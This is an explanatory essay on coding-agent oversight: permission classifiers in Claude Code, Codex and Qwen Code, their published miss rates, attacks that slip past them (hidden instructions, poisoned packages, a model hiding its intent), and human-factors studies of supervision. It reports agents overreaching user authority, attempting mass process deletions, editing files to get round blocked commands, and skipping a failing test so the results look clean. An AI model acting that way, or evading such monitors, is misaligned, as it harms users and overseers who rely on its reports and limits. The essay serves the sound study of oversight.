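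It helps to check the situation as well as the command. Anthropic now gives its classifier the status of an upload's destination (public, private or trusted) and, before a reset, the project's unsaved changes. But someone has to know which information matters and where to find it. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name. That job might have belonged to someone else, and the command alone didn't show whose it was. Deciding what the user meant takes judgement, so some systems use a model for this part.

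Rules that match the text of a command also miss other ways of achieving the same effect. Anthropic's example settings block curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, but a Python script can make the same transfer. Conversely, a broad permission can allow commands with very different effects, as with the users who let Claude Code run any Python program.

Even a rule that looks narrow can be broad. The same example settings allow the command that runs a project's tests. A file in the project determines what that command does, and in auto mode the agent can edit project files without a check. An agent could therefore write any command into that file and run it as a test. Auto mode sets aside permissions of this kind too, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them will inevitably be incomplete.

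Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Stopping one process on a company's servers may be routine, but during a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they could do this damage. A rule applied to each process separately might have allowed every command.

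Designers can write rules that take earlier actions into account. One could require approval after the tenth deletion in a session, and another could block outside connections once the agent has read a password. Under auto mode's instructions, the classifier must treat a chain of commands on one line as a single action and examine the contents of a file that the agent writes and then runs. But each rule covers only a combination that someone anticipated. A stricter limit on deletions would also interrupt the developer whenever the agent cleaned up a folder of temporary files.

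## Classifiers that decide which actions reach a person

No fixed rule can settle whether the instruction "clean up old branches" covers branches on a shared server. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (a similar agent built around the Qwen models) leave such cases to a permission classifier, which answers approval requests in the user's place. The evidence in this section is therefore about approval requests, except for the notices Claude Code now sends about blocked actions.

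### From proposed action to decision

Anthropic published the design of Claude Code's classifier in March 2026. If the fixed tiers don't settle an action, typically a shell command or a web request, it goes to the classifier before the action runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the pending one. Anthropic removes the agent's own words because they might persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool output, where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

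Without the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier lacks information it sometimes needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Anthropic tried including both sources, but the classifier then did worse on a test of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases of overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

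The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows run immediately. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reasons step by step about the same material and can overturn the block. Most actions pass the fast stage, so Anthropic uses the slower one only when there is some doubt.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal in place of the command's output, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In the March version, Claude Code stopped the agent and brought in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no user was present, it ended the run.

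That last rule determined when the user was alerted. It counted refusals, regardless of how serious the refused actions were. An agent that tried once to delete a production database and then moved on would not trigger it, but an agent that tried three harmless ways of uploading a test file might. The rule also could not alert the user to actions the classifier wrongly allowed, because it didn't count them.

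Claude Code now tells users somewhat more about blocked actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its product documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code shows a notification for each blocked action and lists it in a tab where the user can approve a retry. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a refusal, which would make these notices rare enough to read. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode now pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a request. If no user is available to ask, the run continues without the blocked action.

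### The first error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first column of figures shows the results if the fast stage's decision were final.

| Test set | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

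The reasoning stage can only turn blocks into approvals, so it inevitably reduced false alarms and added misses. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that they resemble the 52 real cases. Adding the reasoning stage to the fast stage would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked from about 849 to 40, and increase the number of harmful actions missed from 0.7 to 1.7 on average.

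The reasoning stage therefore lets through one more harmful action and avoids about 810 needless blocks. This is worthwhile if a miss does less than roughly 780 times as much harm as a needless block. If a block delays the agent by a minute, the break-even point is about 13 hours of damage. Most mistakes in a project folder would do less damage than that, but losing a production database could easily do more.

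False alarms also count towards the hand-over to the user. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach twenty needless refusals after about 235 actions, fewer than the 300 in the example session. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's explanation of the misses is more useful. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it could mistake a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) for consent to a forced upload that overwrites the project's shared history.

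### Later changes and outside tests

The March error rates may no longer describe the product, because the classifier has changed a good deal since then. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it also receives the project's file of standing instructions. Some rules are looser. In March the classifier blocked uploads directly to a project's main branch, but by November it allowed them in the repository where the agent was working. Other rules are stricter or more detailed, such as a ban on using wildcards to clear shared temporary folders.

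Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among those unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

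Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. In auto mode, all 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models. But without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test therefore provides much more evidence about the models than about the classifier.

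Independent researchers got far worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as cleaning up files without specifying which ones. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those that went too far. Over a third of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which a fixed tier allows without sending them to the classifier. Of the 160 actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

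The gap was widest for clean-up tasks, where 92.9% of the harmful actions got through. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent edited the file that recorded what existed, with much the same effect. A designer who exempts file edits from review because they are easy to reverse must be sure the files don't control anything else.

A command may also be harmful with no sign of it in the text, as with the test command described earlier, whose effects depend on a file in the project. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a protected file, and paired each with a version in which the same command is harmless.

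With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without any approval. On another set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. The tests used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier model, and the agent without approval ran in different software, so these results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product.

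Wu and colleagues' alternative, called Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same approving model, it cut harm on the paired tasks from 62.7% to 6.9% and blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. In a version outside Claude Code, the same model without the report blocked 61.8% of the twins because it lacked the information to distinguish them from the dangerous tasks.

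The trial run can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, so Caper has to cut off the network. A malicious tool might also detect the trial and act harmlessly until it is over. But the tests suggest that some misses come from a lack of information and that stricter instructions wouldn't fix them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions rather than artificial tasks. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The severity scale ran from 0 (a reversible change to local files) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), and harm counted as serious at 7 or above. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

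The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who chose auto mode before it became the default may have had different projects, skills or habits from those on manual approval. Some people on manual approval may also have had broad allow-rules, in which case auto mode is partly being compared with no review at all.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Auto mode sessions may well run longer, which would give the safety systems more to flag. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or the flagging rates. It could compare the modes more reliably by assigning willing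 users to one at random and counting the harm in all their sessions.

### How three products compare

The three agents differ in which actions they send to a classifier and in what they do after a refusal. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, OpenAI's *Auto-review* from May 2026, and Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, which describes version 0.17.

| Product | What runs without a classifier | What the classifier receives | When the user has to step in |
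|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading, and most edits inside the project | User's messages, most tool calls and standing instructions | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| Codex | Anything its sandbox already permits | User's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool output | When the agent asks, or after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Qwen Code | Reading, and edits inside the project | User's messages and tool calls | After 3 blocks in a row |

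A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. In May 2026, OpenAI's default was still for the user to review the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox, so people who wanted automatic review had to choose it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how few actions reach a person when a classifier handles approvals. Out of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The classifier reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have sent the user all 720 requests. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach.

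Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested all three products on the 128 ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues had written. They recorded 143 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Later, without running the actions, they resubmitted them to the classifiers twice, once with the original request and once with an added sentence stating which objects the agent could change, such as only those belonging to a particular user and project.

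| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed with the original request | Missed with the scope stated | False alarms with the original request | False alarms with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the classifiers barely distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones. While the agents were working, Codex's classifier blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code's blocked 46% and 37%, which is slightly better than chance, but the difference could easily be luck.

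Stronger models didn't help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

The reason is that 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and the agent began deleting a colleague's. A careful person who saw only the request might also have approved that.

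More information about the target helped only once the scope was clear. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure, and stating the scope cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool output then cut it to 2%, though the same output had not helped with the original requests. Tool output can show that a job belongs to somebody else, but this matters only if the user has limited the task to their own jobs.

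Codex's remaining misses came instead from its classifier rating authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. It usually commented that the effects were small or reversible, though a colleague whose files disappeared might disagree.

### Why the miss rates differ

Published miss rates for Claude Code's classifier range from about 6% to 70%, even without counting the actions that bypass it.

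| Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to testers | 11% |
| Real cases of overreach, March 2026 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, tested by Ji and colleagues | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, tested by Yang and colleagues | 42–67% |
| The same actions with the scope stated | 8% |

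Most of the difference comes from how visible the harm is. Sending a password file to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user asked for, but a command that deletes a colleague's files looks wrong only to someone who knows whose they are and whether the user meant to include them. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to different kinds of work, and don't consider the two results contradictory.

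Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind for a classifier to catch. The ambiguous requests have the opposite bias because they were deliberately written to be unclear.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents did more than a harmless task required. Claude Code never overreached when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but it did so in 17.1% of runs on the same scenarios without that statement. Yang and colleagues also got different results when they put the same 24 Claude Code actions through its classifier three times. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so the table gives a range.

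An average user's miss rate therefore depends on how often their requests leave the limits unspecified, which nobody has measured. When the limits are unspecified, agents tend to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and another agent with deliberately incomplete instructions, and 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

### Stating the limits in advance

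The easiest remedy may be for the user to state the task's scope in a sentence. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the scope stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The agents had needed this information as much as the classifiers did. With it, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

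The researchers took those statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users forget things, and often don't know that a folder contains a colleague's work. However, the same idea works for rules that an organisation writes once. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), clearer examples of a policy's boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms in all twelve models tested. The model with the best result missed 1.5% of violations, down from 13.6%.

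In Claude Code, an instruction such as "don't push" makes the classifier block matching actions until the user lifts the block. Anthropic warns that the classifier looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, whereas a deny rule is permanent. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so the user has to think of the limits beforehand.

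### Learning one user's choices

A classifier could also learn the limits from what a user has allowed before. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for permission to share personal data, such as giving a passport number to a travel tool. They asked 205 people what they would share in imagined situations, then had a language model predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of people with similar preferences.

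| Earlier situations from the same user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 2 to 8 | 82.1% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

These figures look better than they are, because people said yes to 69% of the requests in the data. A system that always said yes would have been right more often than the model with no history, although it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. With the full history, the model still wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests people had refused.

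The model was more accurate when it could leave difficult cases to the user. It reached 94.4% accuracy when it decided only the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about. Despite this high accuracy, the user would still be interrupted to answer the other three quarters.

It is unclear how well the method would work for coding agents. The participants gave considered answers about types of data, and the researchers kept only firm ones ("always share" or "never share"). Claude Code's records consist largely of approvals that users may have clicked without reading. A model trained on those would learn to approve nearly everything. Whether a deletion should be approved also depends more on what is in the folder than on personal taste.

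### The case for replacing human approval

The argument for letting a classifier decide rests on how people handle approval requests now. Anthropic points out that users approve almost every request, and that its paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users take the same shortcuts around requests as Claude Code users. They also argue that the approver should be separate from the agent, because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat a refusal as another obstacle. If the realistic alternative is no review, a classifier with a 17% miss rate prevents most of the harm.

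Anthropic also reports that auto mode users in organisations ship about 25% more pull requests, which suggests a productivity benefit. Those users chose the mode, however, so the figure has the same weakness as the comparison of flagged sessions. More pull requests also give people more to review.

Simon Willison's main objection is that a model gives no guarantee. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He noted that the classifier's default rules allowed the agent to install the packages a project lists, which offers no protection if someone has tampered with one of them. In August, he described a package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second package, which steals data, to fetch some files before running the tests. Each step looks like ordinary work, and he couldn't see how any version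 of auto mode would stop the attack. He proposed keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Trębacz and colleagues concede that their own testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's classifier. They also warn that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. However, a sandbox used alongside a classifier can limit what a missed action reaches.

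Anthropic also makes an exception for high-stakes work. In March, it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August, when it announced the new default, it recommended that users review changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code's approval rules still apply in auto mode, so a developer could require approval for deployments and database changes and leave the rest to the classifier. They would then receive a handful of requests, about actions they had already decided to review.

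## What a supervisor loses when routine actions go unreported

Suppose the rules and the classifier work well, and the developer gets messages about only five of the session's 300 actions, all of them worth reading. The other 295 include most of the work, and the developer may later need to know about some of them, even though none was worth reporting at the time.

For example, early in the session the agent can't connect to the shared test database, so it switches the project to a small local copy. An hour later, a test fails because the copy lacks some older customer records, and the agent changes a setting to skip that test. Both actions are edits inside the project that anyone could reverse, so the agent only logs them. After three hours, the agent asks the developer to approve a script that will change the structure of the real database. The latest test run, which skipped the failing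 test, shows no failures.

By then the developer has lost something at each of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. They never perceived the switch to the local copy. They can see that no test is failing but don't comprehend why. They can't project that the script may fail on the older records, which no test has covered.

The log contains all of this, but after 180 actions it takes an hour to read at 20 seconds an entry. Selective reporting saves the developer that hour unless something goes wrong, in which case they have to catch up in a hurry.

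People who have been supervising an automated system struggle to take over when it fails, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a presentation on the subject, Endsley distinguishes losing track of the system from losing track of the automation that controls it. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to enter an angle of 3.3 degrees.

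Most research on the problem varies how much a machine does rather than how many notices it sends, so it applies only indirectly to reporting.

### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours after leaving Taipei, when its outer right engine lost power. *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

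With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, which this autopilot couldn't use. Instead, the autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left, and had to turn it further as the aircraft slowed.

| Time | Position of the control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
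| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until the autopilot reached its limit, the attitude indicator, which displays the aircraft's pitch and bank, gave little cause for concern. The only signs that the situation was getting worse were the falling airspeed and the angle of the wheel, and the captain didn't normally check the wheel. When the aircraft began to roll, the attitude indicator showed the roll, but the captain was watching the airspeed indicator next to it.

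At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain, disoriented in cloud, regained full control only at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and large pieces of the tail broke off.

The crew knew the engine had failed but didn't know how close the autopilot was to its limit. The NTSB concluded that the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the instruments probably caused the accident, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. A captain flying by hand would have had to make the growing correction and would probably have noticed it.

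### Norman's case for better feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued instead that the fault on the flight was poor feedback, not too much automation, because a first officer making the same correction would have mentioned it.

Norman wrote that once the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to find the cause and act. The NTSB, counting from the loss of engine power, thought they had more than enough. The captain disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds after it reached the limit, and three minutes and 40 seconds after the engine first failed to respond. A remark about the autopilot's growing correction would have been most useful in the two and a half minutes before it reached the limit.

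Norman describes another flight on which someone did speak up. The autopilot was correcting for a fuel leak that had made one wing lighter. The second officer mentioned that one tank was losing fuel although the engines were drawing on another. Nobody yet knew why, but the comment led the captain to look around the cockpit and notice that the wheel had turned to one side. The crew then disconnected the autopilot and confirmed that the aircraft was out of balance.

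A third case, from 1979, didn't involve automation. The captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated while landing in Massachusetts, possibly because of a heart attack. The first officer made the standard callouts and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied, so the silence didn't seem unusual. The aircraft crashed. Selective reporting creates a similar ambiguity. If a developer normally hears nothing for an hour, another silent hour may mean that all is well or that the reporting has broken down.

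Flight 006 is still a poor argument for reporting every action. The wheel moved whenever the autopilot adjusted its correction, so the crew already had nearly full reporting. Norman acknowledged that the information was available and said the problem was that nothing drew attention to it. In an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the second officer overlooked the wheel again, despite having read the report of the original incident. A separate notice for each adjustment would probably have been just as easy to miss. The crew needed a single message that the correction had grown and was nearing its limit, or a display that made the trend obvious.

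Norman also warned against overusing alarms and against feedback like a back-seat driver's nagging. He suggested that designers often leave feedback out because the equipment works without it. He wrote that a programmer could easily make an autopilot announce one known trend, but that recognising any unusual trend would take more intelligence than automation had in 1989.

### Taking over after a failure

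Better messages would solve only part of the problem. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then had to continue after it failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes of lost awareness, including complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. People kept more awareness when they kept more control over the task.

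Notices inform the reader but leave them passive. If Endsley and Kiris are right, a developer who reads 300 notices may be little better prepared to take over than one who reads five, and making some of the decisions might help more than reading about all of them. The NTSB's point about flying by hand supports this view. But poor feedback and passivity could both have contributed to the accident, and improving one wouldn't necessarily compensate for the other.

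Complacency may also become a bigger problem as automation improves. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because after hundreds or thousands of hours without trouble, supervisors come to expect it to work. A good agent with a good filter would give its supervisor similarly long uneventful stretches.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments measured how results changed as a machine took over more of a task, using a correlation from −1 to 1 in which positive values mean improvement. The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond helping people analyse information and began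 to choose actions, as coding agents do.

The results behind these averages vary a lot. Five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure found that it got worse with more automation, and five of the eleven that measured situation awareness found that it got worse too. The rest found no effect or an improvement.

Most of the participants were also not professional operators. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such experiments could predict performance in complex work, arguing that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. They then tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that they did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack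 Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the simulation and its measures were too limited to contradict the effect. This dispute makes it risky to apply the averages to experienced developers.

Even if the lumberjack effect holds for developers, it doesn't settle how much an agent should report. The experiments varied how much of the work the machine did. An agent does the same work whether it sends a developer five notices or 300, so the experiments don't show how much awareness the extra 295 would preserve.

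### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how well people judge a coding agent's finished work. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The study didn't use notices or approval requests for individual actions, but a passed check resembles a missing notice because neither prompts the person to look further.

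People resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the required ones, but often it couldn't have exposed the problem. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would. In 35 cases people produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they drew the wrong conclusion from it, so more information wouldn't have been enough.

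Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This could mean that a failure restores attention only briefly, and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

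The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. People resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure made them more careful only for a while, their success rate should have fallen back to roughly 39%, not to 9%. Chance or differences between the tasks may explain part of the drop. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

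The researchers had planted the defects, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. No group received a running account of the agent's steps, so the study can't show whether notices would have helped. It does suggest that supervisors who lack an important fact often don't realise it, so it is risky to rely on them to ask for the log when they need it.

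### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on fading skills, weaker critical thinking and over-reliance on AI, and they describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count users' approvals as successes when training agents, hurried approvals could lead to agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which people would approve even more readily.

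This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary or comes from other activities, such as writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly supervisors' skills fade or whether the loss is permanent.

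The slogan also combines a loss of skill with a loss of attention. A developer may forget how to write database code because the agent writes all of it. This would happen whether they received 300 notices or none, since reading about work is little substitute for doing it. Attention, however, can fail within a single session, partly because of repeated messages.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that reflect this difference. To keep people attentive, they recommend deliberate friction, which makes the person think before the agent goes ahead. A developer might have to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" To preserve skills, they recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest taking breaks, rotating between tasks, and sharing long-running supervision among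 several people in shifts.

### Friction and the case for fewer interruptions

Friction is practical only when messages are rare, so it is compatible with the case for fewer interruptions. A two-minute question before each of 300 actions would add ten hours to a five-hour session, while asking it before only five actions would add ten minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also treat a supervisor's attention as scarce. They recommend limits within which an agent can act without approval, automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and reviewing related changes in batches. All of these would reduce the number of messages.

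The disagreement is about how the supervisor should use the time this saves. Anthropic says fewer approvals free experienced users to monitor the agent and interrupt when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can stay ready to intervene if they mostly watch, and the experiment by Endsley and Kiris gives them some support. But the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands showed that frequent approval requests don't keep people active either, since clicking "yes" by reflex takes hardly any more thought than ignoring a notice.

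Demanding questions may also drive users away. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Many Claude Code users responded to frequent permission requests by writing broad allow-rules, and they might find ways to avoid demanding questions too. An organisation could make the questions compulsory, but some developers would then type whatever let them continue.

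Rotating supervisors halfway through a session restores attention but can lower situation awareness, because the new supervisor knows nothing about the first 150 actions. Changing supervisors between tasks is safer than changing them during one. A supervisor who alternates between doing a task with the agent and doing it alone avoids the handover and also maintains skill.

The evidence that people handle large numbers of routine messages badly is stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of friction. So it makes sense to remove the routine messages first, then use some of the time saved for a few decisions that require active thought. In the database example, before approving the script, the developer could list the tests that should cover the older customer records and check that they had run. That would take a few minutes and reveal the skipped test, without any notices about the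 180 earlier actions.

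## Reporting plans, states and outcomes instead of single actions

A developer who gets only five messages about a session of 300 actions can still keep track of the rest. They can approve a plan beforehand, be told about departures from it, check a display of the current state, read an occasional digest, and open the log where something looks wrong. All of these leave out detail, which may include a mistake. The evidence on these methods comes from plan approvals, control-room displays and reviews of work in progress or already finished, and hardly any of it concerns notifications.

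### Approving a plan before the work starts

A plan is an approval request that covers many actions at once. In the database example, the agent might have proposed four steps: write a script that converts the customer records, update the code that reads them, run every test against the shared test database, and ask before doing anything to the real one. The developer could read that in a minute and, if they objected, redirect the agent with one sentence before it started work.

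Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. They also plan the work with the agent and review the result afterwards, and some watch the agent while it runs.

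Planning took real effort, as developers split tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, questioned the agent's proposals and sometimes wrote the central lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently. The main difficulty was knowing how much to specify, because experienced developers take requirements such as security for granted, but an agent may overlook any that nobody wrote down.

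Few of the 17 developers interviewed watched the agent while it worked. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the reason is that the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. This can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve less often and interrupt more often, because interrupting doesn't require constant watching. Even those users let about ten in eleven turns run without interrupting, and several of the developers interviewed noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run.

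When reviewing the result, developers often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and added, "I don't care what it does in between." In the database example, this habit could be worse than having no plan, because the developer had approved a step that ran every test against the shared database, and a report of no failing tests would seem to confirm that the step had gone well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study in which involving users in planning didn't help them judge when to trust the agent.

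The developers took other shortcuts. They accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. Another developer, however, read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all were frequent users doing fairly small tasks, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

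### Why people refuse more plans than single actions

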